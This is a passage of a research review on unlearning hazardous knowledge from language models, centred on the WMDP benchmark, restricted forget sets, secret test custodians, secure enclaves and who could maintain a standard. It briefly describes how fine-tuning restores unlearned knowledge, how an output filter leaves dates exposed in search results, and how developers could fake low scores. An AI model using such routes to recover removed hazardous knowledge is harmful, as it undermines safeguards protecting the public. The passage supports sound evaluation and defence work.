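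The strongest argument for uniformity may be that it made this criticism possible. Thaker and colleagues could expose these weaknesses with a few small changes because so many teams had used the same questions and published their models. If every paper had its own private test, each test would probably have its own flaws, and nobody would find most of them.

Thaker and colleagues doubt that better benchmarks will be enough, because developers tend to tailor their methods to each improved test. They recommend held-out questions in formats that developers haven't seen, a clear statement of what an attacker can do, and eventually methods with mathematical guarantees. Guarantees are most realistic when the unwanted data entered the model in a separate round of fine-tuning that someone can repeat. Knowledge of biology doesn't enter a model that way, and they would prefer to call its removal "censorship"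 or "alignment" instead of unlearning. The first two recommendations would still apply to removing such knowledge.

One experiment in *K-Bench* used an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B that could look up LUME records in a database. Its final answers included the date of birth on 99.4% of queries. A filter on the model's output cut this to 1.4%, but the database search results still contained the date on 99.4% of queries. This is a further reason for caution, because a standard test that checks only the final answer would have recorded an almost complete success. The filter doesn't change the weights, so this isn't a failure of unlearning in the strict sense, but someone who can see the search results would still get the date.

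### Is there a common protocol now?

Shankar and colleagues, who surveyed work up to mid-2026, conclude that machine-unlearning studies are still difficult to compare directly because the field has no unified standard. *K-Bench*, which came out two months after the survey, introduces another set of tests and its own score.

For hazardous knowledge, OpenUnlearning settles only some of the decisions behind a result:

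| Decision | What a user of OpenUnlearning gets for WMDP |
|---|---|
| Base model | A choice of several, including Zephyr-7B |
| Forget set | WMDP's biology and cybersecurity texts, or the user's own; nothing for chemistry |
| Retain set | The user's choice |
| Tuning budget | The user's choice; the 27 trials apply only to the TOFU comparison |
| Stopping rule | A number of passes that the user sets |
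| Forget test | The current 3,668 WMDP questions, with a standard prompt |
| Retention test | MMLU with a standard prompt, plus other exams if the user wants them |

The two tests are close to uniform, which is progress, since earlier papers reported different scores even for untouched models. But the retain set is still not standardised, and changing it shifted biology accuracy by 39 points in the Adaptive RMU experiment. Neither contest filled this gap, because neither covered hazardous knowledge. The SemEval organisers list the removal of whole capabilities, such as coding in a particular language, only as future work.

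Researchers could make their results much easier to compare, without agreeing on any of these choices, by publishing the unlearned model and the exact configuration file behind each number. An OpenUnlearning configuration file already records the method, data, number of passes and learning rate. Without such a file, the attempt to reproduce SimNPO's result failed.

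## Why is the most hazardous material not shared?

Researchers don't share the most hazardous material because a forget set that covers a hazard well is also a good guide to it. TOFU's developers could publish all their data because it describes invented authors and nobody can misuse it. A forget set for biological weapons has to cover the information a model should lose, and an attacker would want to learn much the same information.

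Improving such a forget set can make it more dangerous. To build WMDP's cybersecurity forget set, Li and colleagues had a language model rate texts from 0 to 10 for technical detail about offensive methods, and kept only those that scored at least 9. *RepSelect* goes further in biology, with a forget set of three short sentences for each of 189 WMDP questions. Each sentence contains little besides the harmful fact. The paper recommends building other forget sets this way because such focused sentences limit the damage to the model's other abilities. If the knowledge were truly dangerous, the forget set would be a short list of the facts an attacker needs.

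### How WMDP's developers drew the line

Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels, and WMDP tests only the middle one:

| Level | Biology | Cybersecurity | What should happen to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | General biology | General computer security | The model keeps it |
| Middle | Expert-level virology and other precursors to bioweapons | Vulnerability research and reverse engineering | WMDP tests it and unlearning removes it |
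| Highest | Instructions for making a dangerous pathogen | The ability to attack critical infrastructure | Nobody publishes it; it should disappear along with the middle level |

The questions therefore need to relate to the knowledge that Li and colleagues couldn't publish, and they used three kinds of connection. Precursors come earlier in the same line of work. For example, research on making existing pathogens more transmissible comes before the development of new viruses. Neighbours are close to the sensitive part of a topic but outside it. These were useful in chemistry, where questions about synthesis or procurement vary widely in how dangerous they are. Components are parts of a larger whole, such as a cyberweapon, for which the developers chose parts with mainly offensive uses.

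All three links are plausible, but a model might lose precursor knowledge and still retain a more dangerous result it learned from another text. CUT also lowered accuracy on 122 private questions about more hazardous biology, which is some evidence that the links hold.

Experts then flagged any questions they considered sensitive, and Li and colleagues removed them immediately. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts judged every question in those subjects. Finally, outside lawyers helped check the benchmark against US export controls, which cover some technical information as well as weapons and other goods.

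This caution left gaps in the test. According to Li and colleagues, a public benchmark can't list every area of dual-use biology. They also added nothing about releasing pandemic pathogens beyond the questions on historical weapons programmes and attacks. A model could score at chance level on WMDP and still know something dangerous about a topic the test leaves out. Even after this screening, Li and colleagues warned that the benchmark might serve as "a roadmap for malicious use".

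Chemistry has a test but no public forget set, and Li and colleagues chose not to unlearn the subject. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* leaves chemistry out of its experiments because it has no forget set. Unlearning the other two subjects, biology and cybersecurity, doesn't remove much chemistry knowledge. Training Zephyr-7B with CUT on texts from those subjects lowered its chemistry accuracy only from 44.2% to 40.5%.

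### Who can get the biology forget set?

The biology forget set consists of published research papers, but researchers have had to request it. They use a form from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that worked on WMDP with the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). Applicants must give their name, email address and any institutional affiliations, and list every collaborator who may have access. Academics must also name the senior researcher in charge of their work. By applying, all applicants agree not to pass the data to anyone else without explicit permission.

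SecureBio invites applicants to get in touch if the data hasn't arrived within 24 hours, so the check is probably light. It may mainly serve to record who has the papers and discourage casual copying.

The current access rules are less clear. CAIS's *WMDP Benchmark*, an online list of the project's datasets, includes the biology forget set (about 24,500 entries, last updated in May 2025) but gives no terms of access. *SHRED*, which appeared in May 2026, still describes WMDP's forget texts as "release-controlled", so some restriction probably remains. CAIS's list shows about 25,700 downloads for the questions and 565 for the biology forget set, so most people who use WMDP evidently want only the questions.

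The ban on sharing also makes results harder to reproduce, even for teams that have the papers. Pal and colleagues, for example, trained on a random 5% of the papers. A team that does this can't post its selection publicly, but it can publish the entry numbers so that other approved users can rebuild it. Entry numbers aren't enough to recreate rewritten papers, and the form doesn't make clear whether the ban covers altered text.

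### Other tests and data behind closed doors

SecureBio and CAIS also developed the Virology Capabilities Test, which is about practical laboratory work. It has 322 multiple-choice questions, written with the help of 57 expert virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Pannu (2025) testified to the US Congress that it covers fundamental knowledge, visual knowledge and the tacit knowledge people usually pick up through practice. Some language models now outperform expert virologists on it.

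In principle, that makes it a harder forget test than WMDP, because a model that has lost textbook facts might still troubleshoot an experiment well. But neither account explains who can obtain the questions. SecureBio also tests models for governments. Its *2025 in Review* mentions a research contract with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and a role in delivering biology evaluations to the EU's AI Office. Officials may therefore see detailed results that other researchers can't check.

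Secrecy is stricter for nuclear weapons, where much of the relevant information is classified. In 2024, Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that a memorandum from President Biden had called on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI safety in classified settings. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration then worked with Anthropic on a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into harmless and concerning ones. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that the risks are hard for a private company to evaluate alone because nuclear information is sensitive.

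FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the NNSA supplied a list of signs of nuclear risk, and the partners wrote more than 300 artificial prompts to validate the classifier. The agency then checked whether the classifier had judged them correctly. Anthropic reports 96% accuracy in preliminary testing and has deployed the classifier on real conversations with its models. It also plans to share the approach with other AI companies through an industry body.

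On 300 prompts, 96% accuracy means about 12 mistakes. Outsiders can't judge how serious those mistakes are without seeing the prompts or the NNSA's list, because that depends on how hard the prompts were. The classifier doesn't change the model's weights, so its accuracy isn't evidence of how well unlearning would work for nuclear knowledge.

AI companies keep much of their own hazard data private too. In 2024, Li and colleagues criticized the companies' tests as private, manual and highly specific, and built WMDP partly for that reason. Some developers remove hazardous text from their training data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none of them describes its filtering method, how much it removes or precisely what effect the filtering has. Without these details, nobody else can repeat the filtering or compare it with unlearning.

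A sensitive subject doesn't always rule out a public test, though. Companies that make DNA to order use software to look for dangerous sequences, and NIST, the US standards institute, built a shared dataset for testing it. NIST replaced the sequences' names with neutral numbers, sent the dataset to the developers for feedback and then put it in a public catalogue. A separate file gives the correct label for each sequence. This was probably easier than publishing a forget set, because the software only has to recognise a sequence, so the dataset doesn't need to include an explanation of how anyone would use it.

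### Working with substitutes

Many researchers train on substitutes for WMDP's forget texts, and Lee, Foote and colleagues describe using other datasets as common practice. Lee, Foote and colleagues wanted cleaner data, and Zhu and colleagues wanted to save expert labour. Restricted access isn't the main reason they give, and the access form, which takes a day to process, is a small obstacle by comparison.

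Substitutes would matter much more for the most hazardous material, since outside researchers would have nothing else. It is hard to say how well they would work. For unlearning the Harry Potter novels, a synthetic textbook from Zhu and colleagues worked better than excerpts from the novels. But with RMU on Llama 3, their biology textbook caused much less forgetting than the WMDP papers. The biology textbook also contains only what GPT-4o-mini would generate, so it probably leaves out the most dangerous material.

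Another option is to test unlearning on a harmless subject. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) uses Wikipedia's biology articles as the forget set and articles on other subjects as the retain set. It treats this as a good stand-in for real cases where a developer wants to remove a whole field. For hazardous knowledge, however, the difficult part is removing a narrow area of biology while keeping the rest, which this experiment doesn't test.

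Li and colleagues offer three harmless tasks: removing physics, economics or law from a model while keeping everything else. Their forget sets come from openly licensed textbooks, so anyone can get them. The table shows their results from applying CUT to Zephyr-7B. For each task, they also tested a closely related subject the model was supposed to keep.

| Subject removed | Accuracy before and after | Related subject | Accuracy before and after |
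|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8%, 22.2% | Mathematics | 34.6%, 33.5% |
| Economics | 60.2%, 29.0% | Econometrics | 45.6%, 36.8% |
| Law | 56.7%, 22.9% | Jurisprudence | 71.3%, 32.4% |

With the same method on Zephyr-7B, unlearning physics lowered the mathematics score by about 1 point, while unlearning law lowered the jurisprudence score by 39. Part of the gap comes from the choice of subjects, because jurisprudence is closer to law than mathematics is to physics, and Zephyr-7B was already weak at mathematics. Even so, someone who had seen only the physics result would badly underestimate the damage from unlearning law. A harmless task may be an equally poor guide to how much unlearning secret hazardous material damages related knowledge.

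Even the official forget texts may not match what WMDP tests. A word search found matches for 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, but *SHRED* reports that only one of the five matches read by hand appeared to involve knowledge that would help with the question. It estimates that the texts cover roughly 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions. A fifth of 46.1% is about 9%, and five matches are too few for a reliable figure, but the overlap does look small. Anyone with both datasets can repeat this check. If the questions were secret, outside researchers could not tell how well their substitute matched.

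### Is the secrecy justified?

People who favour openness can point out that WMDP's biology papers are already public. The questions are public too, so a determined reader could search for the papers behind them. Li and colleagues themselves say that some of the riskier areas they cover are mainly knowledge that a low-skilled person can easily find online. Sondej and Yang consider the existing forget texts mostly harmless.

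Openness also improves the research. Li and colleagues argue that private tests limit scientific work on reducing misuse. Thaker and colleagues, for example, needed public questions and models to criticize WMDP as they did.

The usual reply is that a collection can be more dangerous than the papers in it. The biology papers came from PubMed, which covers tens of millions of publications. Experts have picked out the ones that matter for a weapon, which could save a novice a lot of work. This argument is weaker than it was in 2024 because AI systems that search the literature may now save similar work. It is also weaker if Sondej and Yang are right that most of the text is harmless, since a novice would still have to find the dangerous parts.

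A better argument for secrecy is that the texts used to remove knowledge from a model can also restore it through fine-tuning. Li and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can download a model's weights can easily reintroduce unlearned information. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the risks and safeguards, notes that fine-tuning has already restored access to hazardous information about pandemic agents in openly available models. A good forget set is ready-made training data for such an attack, so publishing it alongside an unlearned model would partly defeat the purpose of unlearning. Publication is also practically irreversible, while the holders of an unpublished dataset can always release it later.

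Anyone can download the short sentences from *RepSelect*, while the full papers have required a form. This light check on the papers seems reasonable, because they may contain methods and details that WMDP's questions leave out, whereas the sentences restate answers to questions that had already passed WMDP's screening. The same reasoning wouldn't justify openly releasing equally short sentences about the most hazardous material.

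### Proposals for graded access

Access doesn't have to be either open or closed. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels for data that could help an AI model to design or improve a pathogen:

| Level | Data | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None |
| 1 | General data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with a record of use |
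| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Verified identity |
| 3 | Traits of viruses that infect humans, such as how easily they spread | Approval of each use |
| 4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the natural forms | Screening of the user in advance |

At the two highest levels, researchers would bring their code to a secure computing environment and take away only results that had passed a check.

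Bloomfield and colleagues want to keep the restrictions narrow because open data speeds up research and lets others reproduce it. They would also lift limits on data about a pathogen that is causing a major outbreak. They criticize earlier access systems, such as the committees at the US National Institutes of Health that can take months to decide who may use human genetic data. Scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible. The proposal therefore includes guaranteed deadlines and a neutral body to hear appeals.

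There is some evidence that controlling data limits what a model can do. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, left viral proteins out of its training data, and it did noticeably worse on tests about viruses. Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, had a similar weakness after its developers left out viruses that infect complex organisms. But when other researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans, it became better at predicting human viruses it hadn't seen, so anyone who had the data could undo part of the effect of leaving it out.

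The boundaries between the levels are less certain. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that measurements of what a virus does are especially dangerous, but they note that several models predict from genetic sequences alone how well a virus will thrive. If sequences turn out to be enough, some data would need to move to a higher level.

The proposal wouldn't settle what to do with WMDP's biology papers, because its rules apply only to newly created data. It also deals mainly with sequences and laboratory measurements, while a language model's forget set consists of ordinary text. Text would need separate criteria, which would be harder to apply because a single paper can contain both harmless background and a dangerous detail.

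Other schemes set different levels of access to models instead of data. Through OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, organisations describe themselves and their planned uses, and OpenAI gives those it approves access for legitimate biological work. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, covers specialised biology software. Such schemes let approved scientists keep using knowledge that a developer has removed or blocked for everyone else. They are less useful for comparing unlearning methods, because that requires the model's weights and a forget set, and permission to query a model provides neither.

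## Can secret data serve as a common test?

Secret data can serve as a common forget test, but it is much harder to use as a common forget set. A forget test needs only a finished model, so whoever holds the questions can run them and publish a score. An unlearning method uses the forget set during training, so whoever holds the texts must either share them with researchers or run the researchers' code for them.

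A custodian is a body that holds secret data and runs tests on it for others. It can organise a secret forget test in several ways, which differ mainly in who sees the questions and who sees the model's weights:

| Arrangement | Who sees the questions | Who sees the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The custodian runs the model itself | The custodian | The custodian |
| The custodian queries the model through its owner's online service | The custodian and the owner | The owner |
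| The custodian publishes the questions but scrambles the answers | Everyone | The owner |
| Both sides send their data to secure hardware | The custodian | The owner |

### A custodian that runs the model

In the simplest arrangement, researchers send their unlearned model to the custodian, who asks it the secret questions and returns only a score. This suits unlearning research well because most of the models are openly available, so nobody needs to hide the weights. The custodian can test every base model with the same prompt, so papers no longer report different scores for the same untouched model. The custodian can also fine-tune the submitted model to see whether the knowledge comes back.

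Some contests already use secret data as a common test. The ARC Prize, a contest in solving abstract visual puzzles, keeps 120 tasks fully private for its final scoring, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Li and colleagues acted as their own custodian when they tested two models on biology questions they had withheld from WMDP.

Closed models are harder to test because their owners won't hand over the weights. The custodian has to send its questions through the owner's online service, where the owner can read them. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey that found 42% of the papers it reviewed may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this way. The leaks amounted to about 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks. Owners can promise not to store the questions, but the custodian has no technical way to check. If the questions are hazardous, a leak could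 cause harm beyond spoiling the test.

### Publishing scrambled answers

Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposes a test that anyone can run without learning the answers. It uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns a text into a string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the text. Websites store passwords in this form. The procedure has five steps:

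1. Experts write questions with short answers. They hash each answer together with its question, so that the same answer to two questions gives two different strings.
2. An auditor sends each expert's questions to the other experts, who answer the ones they can and hash their answers in the same way.
3. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered or on which their hashes disagree. The auditor never sees the answers themselves.
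4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions and hashes.
5. A developer has a model answer the questions, hashes its answers and counts the matches.

Hashing the answers wouldn't keep them secret for WMDP's four-choice questions, because an attacker could hash all four options and see which one matches. Bricman suggests a deliberately slow hash function that takes about a minute per guess on one core of an ordinary processor. Even so, trying every option for all 1,273 biology questions would take about 85 hours on one core, or less than an hour on 100 cores.

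The questions therefore need answers that are hard to guess but have only one correct form, such as the standard name of a chemical. Random guessing scores close to zero, and there are no answer options to give clues. However, an answer that is off by a single character counts as wrong. The format also rules out questions about how to carry out a procedure, and knowledge of procedures may be more dangerous than knowledge of facts.

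A language model can help an attacker by ranking the likely answers. Trying its 100 best guesses would take 100 minutes per question, so even a model that rarely gets the answer right on its first guess could help the attacker recover it.

Unlearning adds another problem because a low score counts as success, and a developer could easily fake one by hashing wrong answers. Bricman accepts that the protocol can't stop anyone from misreporting a score, and hopes that cryptographic proofs might eventually solve this. If the model is open, other people can at least repeat the test.

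The questions also stay readable, and they could draw attention to a dangerous topic. Bricman suggests mixing in many less sensitive questions as false leads. But if only 10% of the questions concern serious hazards, an unlearned model that scores 10% might have lost all of the dangerous knowledge or none of it. *Hashmarks* reports no trial with a language model. The protocol also looks unsuitable for any topic where the question alone reveals too much.

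### Secure hardware

A secure enclave is a protected environment inside a computer. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so that even the company running the computer can't read it. Each chip also has a secret key built in by its manufacturer, and uses it to sign a hash of the software that is running. Outsiders can check that signature before they send any data. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a model's owner and an evaluator can use an enclave to keep secrets from each other:

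1. One side starts the enclave, and both check the signed hash of its software.
2. The owner uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads the questions and the scoring code.
3. Each side reviews the other's code. Either can hide parts of its code, provided that software confirms that the hidden parts call only approved functions that can't send data out.
4. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever they agreed should have it.
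5. The enclave shuts down and erases what it held.

The first trial used public data in place of secret data. In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for such tests, worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute to test GPT-2 on five rows of a public biology dataset. In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had put a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, through tests that other organisations kept secret.

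AVERI, an institute that evaluates AI systems, used unpublished prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark. The prompts covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, and topics such as hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses. The technical report gives no scores for the model, and neither test involved unlearning.

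The protection in these tests was incomplete. Google's code for running the model used proprietary components, and replacing them all would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI agreed to proceed although it couldn't inspect everything. The trial also ran on Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave is safe as long as the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer don't collude. In this trial, Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner, the party that wasn't supposed to see the prompts. A custodian of biological or nuclear secrets would probably want another company's cloud and an independent check of the software.

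Speed is no longer a serious obstacle on suitable hardware. When Rajore and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B on an H100 graphics processor, switching on the protection made the model about 1% slower. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that a newer generation of chips also runs almost as fast with protection as without it, after some tuning.

Enclaves without a graphics processor do much worse. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran Llama-3.1-8B in one at about 48 times the usual cost per word. They also had to compress the weights to 4 bits, and the model scored 51.4% on MMLU, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on a graphics processor. The compression could distort a comparison of unlearning methods, because the same kind reversed the ranking of RMU and NPO on the books in MUSE.

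Their design would help with comparisons, though, because the enclave publishes a signed record that ties the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. Researchers could then prove that two papers used the same secret questions. The record would also make it hard to submit one model and release another.

Cryptography also allows a model to be tested on secret data without trusted hardware, but it is slow. In the system that Rajore and colleagues tried, Llama-2-7B took about 12.3 seconds per example instead of 0.05. At that rate, their test of 5,153 examples would take about 17.5 hours instead of less than five minutes, and the model's owner and the data's owner would have to exchange about 199 terabytes of data. Both must also know the model's architecture.

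The Google trial used a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, which is enough for the small models in most unlearning papers. But those models are mostly open, so a custodian could test them without an enclave. The largest closed models, for which enclaves would be most useful, need many linked processors, and Trask and colleagues leave this for future work. In *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the US agency NIST announces joint research on tests in which the data, model or benchmark has to stay confidential, for example for national security.

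### Sending the method to the forget set

If teams share only a secret forget test, each still chooses its own forget set, so the scores reflect both the data and the method. They can help a developer who wants the safest model, but they don't show which method is better. Comparing methods on a secret forget set requires the custodian to do the training.

The 2024 trial suggests how this could work. The custodian publishes mock data with the same format as the real data but invented contents. Researchers write their code using the mock data and submit it for review, and the custodian runs the approved code on the real texts. No one appears to have published a comparison of unlearning methods done this way.

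One difficulty is deciding what the custodian should send back. The unlearned model's weights could reveal the secret data, because someone could submit code that trains the model to memorise the forget set. Even a method submitted in good faith can leave traces of the data it removed. Returning only scores is safer, but then no one else can attack the model or look for damage that the custodian's tests missed.

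The computing time is manageable for small models. The comparison that introduced PINT took roughly 36 hours on an H100 for each method on each benchmark. At that rate, a custodian could tune 20 methods on one small model in about 700 hours. Larger models would take longer. The speed measurements above are for running a model in an enclave, so the slowdown for training could be different.

Debugging is probably a bigger problem. Mock data can show that the code runs, but not that the method makes a model forget anything. RMU's results on Llama 3 depended heavily on the source of the forget texts, so a method that works on a public substitute could easily fail on the secret set. Researchers would normally look at training logs and sample answers to find out why, but these can contain pieces of the secret texts. The custodian could instead run an automatic search over settings that the researchers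 specify in advance. This would also give every method the same tuning budget.

Both sides also need to trust each other's work. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that agreeing on and running the tiny test in 2024 took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data and running the test took only 71 seconds of that. Unlearning code is longer and relies on more outside software, so reviewing it would take longer. The researchers also have to trust the custodian to run their method correctly. A mistake like the one in OpenUnlearning's UNDIAL code might go unnoticed in a private test.

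### Does WMDP predict results on secret questions?

An easier option is to keep using public data and occasionally check it against secret data. Li and colleagues ran such a check with the 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive, testing Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B before and after unlearning with CUT. Each time, the model's accuracy on these questions was similar to its accuracy on the public biology questions, and they concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

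This is useful evidence that the forgetting extended beyond the public questions. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the public questions fell by 36 points, and a similar fall on 122 other questions would be far too large to be chance.

But the check is imprecise. For a model that scores about 30% on 122 questions, the standard error is about four points, so its accuracy on a larger set of such questions could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 38%. The model could therefore be guessing, or it could still retain considerable knowledge.

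The four comparisons also share the same questions, method and collection of forget texts. Both models score high before unlearning and low afterwards, so almost any two biology tests affected by CUT would appear to agree. Such agreement doesn't show that the public and secret questions would rank different methods in the same order. Two methods would have to differ by about 12 points on the secret questions before the gap clearly exceeded noise, assuming their errors are unrelated.

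The withheld questions came from the same writing process as the public ones, so they probably have a similar style and draw on similar papers. A dangerous fact from a different part of the literature might survive unlearning even if the model did badly on all 122 questions. There is no comparable check for cybersecurity or chemistry.

Public and private questions don't always match this well. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) notes that the public test tasks in the benchmark's previous version were easier than the private ones. WMDP's developers have also removed some of the public biology questions since the check.

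The check would be fairly easy to improve. Researchers have already published models unlearned on WMDP's topics with different methods and forget sets. Whoever holds the 122 questions could run them on a few dozen of these models and report whether the two tests rank the models similarly. This would need no new training and would reveal only scores.

### Repeated submissions

Each published score reveals a little about a secret test. Participants in the four ARC contests between 2020 and 2024 received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) warns that this creates a significant risk of overfitting, because participants can keep whichever changes to their systems raise the score.

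Even without deliberate tuning, repeated attempts make results look better than they are. Suppose researchers submit 20 unlearned models, each with a true accuracy of 30%, to a 122-question test. If the models' errors are independent, the lowest score will typically be about 22% by luck. A team that reports only this score will seem to have reached chance level.

The ARC organisers now use one hidden set for scores during the contest and another for the final result. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a scoring rule for contests where participants keep adapting to earlier scores. It updates a team's published score only when a new submission beats the team's previous best by a clear margin, so participants learn very little about the hidden data from small changes. A custodian could combine the two approaches and limit the number of submissions. More questions would also help, but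 experts have to write them, and each one about a serious hazard is another secret to protect.

### Errors that nobody outside can see

FrontierMath, a mostly private mathematics benchmark, shows how many errors a secret test can contain. In June 2026, its developer, the research group Epoch AI, released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that the group had found faults in two of the hardest problems earlier that year and adjusted several models' scores. The problems are extremely difficult, so this error rate may not apply to biology questions. But models had been scored on the faulty problems long before the update.

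In an unlearning experiment, a wrong answer key marks a model's correct answers as wrong. This lowers its score before unlearning and so understates how much unlearning removed. Outsiders can't check secret questions for these errors, or for shortcuts such as always choosing the longest option. A custodian should at least publish the scores that such shortcuts achieve, along with the scores of several untouched models.

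Random checks can catch widespread errors without exposing the whole test. Rajore and colleagues propose that an auditor inspect only a random sample of the questions. If 42% of the questions were faulty, a sample of ten would almost certainly include at least one faulty question. Detecting rarer errors requires larger samples. To be confident that at least 95% of the questions are sound, the auditor would have to inspect about 100 and find no faults, which would expose most of a 122-question test.

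The custodian could also show the auditor good questions and then use different ones in the test. To prevent this, Rajore and colleagues suggest that the custodian first publish a cryptographic commitment to each question, which hides the question but prevents anyone from changing it later. The auditor chooses which questions to reveal, and a secure enclave can later confirm that the test used the committed questions.

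A custodian of hazard questions should say from the start who can read them, including anyone who paid for them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owns them and can see the solutions, except for a holdout set. Epoch AI needs OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else. One of the companies whose models the test measured could therefore see most of this "private" test, and contributors and researchers raised concerns because Epoch AI hadn't made the arrangement clear enough.

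## Who could set and maintain a standard?

No organisation maintains a full standard for unlearning hazardous knowledge, and none of the obvious candidates looks able to do the job alone. Research groups know the methods but have little authority. Governments can see secret hazard data but have political aims. The formal standards bodies don't seem to have started work on unlearning.

The job has at least six parts. The table shows how WMDP's developers have handled each of them.

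| Job | What happened with WMDP |
|---|---|
| Define the hazard | The developers chose the topics with experts and removed questions that looked too sensitive |
| Hold the data | They published most questions, withheld 122 on biology and let SecureBio handle requests for the biology forget set |
| Fix the protocol | They named one version of the testing software but left users to choose their own unlearning settings |
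| Correct errors | They revised the questions twice in 2024 after outsiders pointed out problems |
| Retire old versions | They replaced the questions under the same name |
| Settle disputes | Users can raise problems on the code page, and the developers decide |

### When one team does everything

Li and colleagues responded quickly at first. In March 2024 they fixed a fault that an outsider had noticed in how the cybersecurity test shuffled its answer options. They made a larger revision in April and credited people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI with help on the biology questions. The advice was probably good, but both companies also build models that people test on WMDP. An independent maintainer could take the same advice and publish its reasons for each change.

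The code repository has no numbered releases, which has probably caused more trouble than the faults themselves. Papers report a score on "WMDP", and readers have to work out from the decimal places which set of questions produced it. A version number beside each score would identify the set.

On the day of the April revision, the developers also replaced CUT with the simpler RMU, which they describe as performing similarly. A CUT score from the first version of the paper and a later RMU score therefore come from different methods tested on different questions. The team that maintains the test also developed one of the leading methods. There is no sign that they changed the questions to favour it, but a maintainer with no method of its own would avoid the suspicion.

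Upkeep also takes time that a team could spend on new research. A snapshot of the repository from around August 2025 showed 11 open issues. Some may be requests for help, but users who find a real error have nobody else to ask for a fix.

### Research groups and non-profits

Dorna and colleagues, who created OpenUnlearning, are the best placed to maintain the protocol. They come from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Carnegie Mellon University and the company DatologyAI. They already maintain TOFU and MUSE, and they publish guidelines for adding benchmarks, methods and measures. They hope that methods and measures will improve together as people criticise both, and they don't want to keep a test fixed.

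OpenUnlearning's maintainers are weakest on hazard data. OpenUnlearning includes WMDP's public material, but WMDP's developers have not handed over maintenance of their benchmark, as the developers of TOFU and MUSE have. The faulty UNDIAL code also shows that someone other than the maintainers needs to check shared software. *K-Bench* did this once, but nobody is responsible for doing it regularly.

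The Center for AI Safety and SecureBio are candidates because they helped create the hazard questions in WMDP. WMDP's instructions are a start on a protocol, since they specify the version of the testing software and point to unlearned models with reproducible settings. But they also encourage users to set the unlearning options according to their own goals. That suits a developer protecting a particular model, but it means two papers can report results from different experiments.

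### Government institutes

Governments have the best claim to define the most serious hazards. NIST's draft guide *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) points out that government agencies have sensitive information about possible attackers and past incidents. A company can measure its model's knowledge, but it may not know which missing knowledge is holding an attacker back.

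The draft lists unlearning as one way to reduce a model's harmful knowledge. Its examples are exact unlearning, approximate unlearning and "zero-shot learning". The last is presumably a slip for zero-shot unlearning, since zero-shot learning normally means doing a task without seeing examples first. The entry includes no test of whether unlearning has worked, although NIST says developers should rely on a safeguard only if they have evidence for it.

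Its advice on chemical and biological tests is more useful. Multiple-choice questions should have plausible wrong options, and testers should compare a small sample with open-ended versions of the same questions. WMDP would benefit from both, since its answer options give clues to the right answer.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has since turned to benchmark practice in general. In January 2026, NIST used *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* to invite comments on a draft about choosing tests, running them and reporting the results. A further publication, which NIST announced in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, covers the statistics of benchmark scores. Neither publication is specifically about unlearning, but both are relevant to unlearning papers, some of which draw large conclusions from a few dozen questions.

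NIST is also building something close to the custodian that a secret forget test would need. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (July 2026) describes a service in which data owners submit a private dataset and model owners submit a model. NIST runs the test, then publishes the score with a measure of its uncertainty. The programme started with three tests and results from a single model, and NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests.

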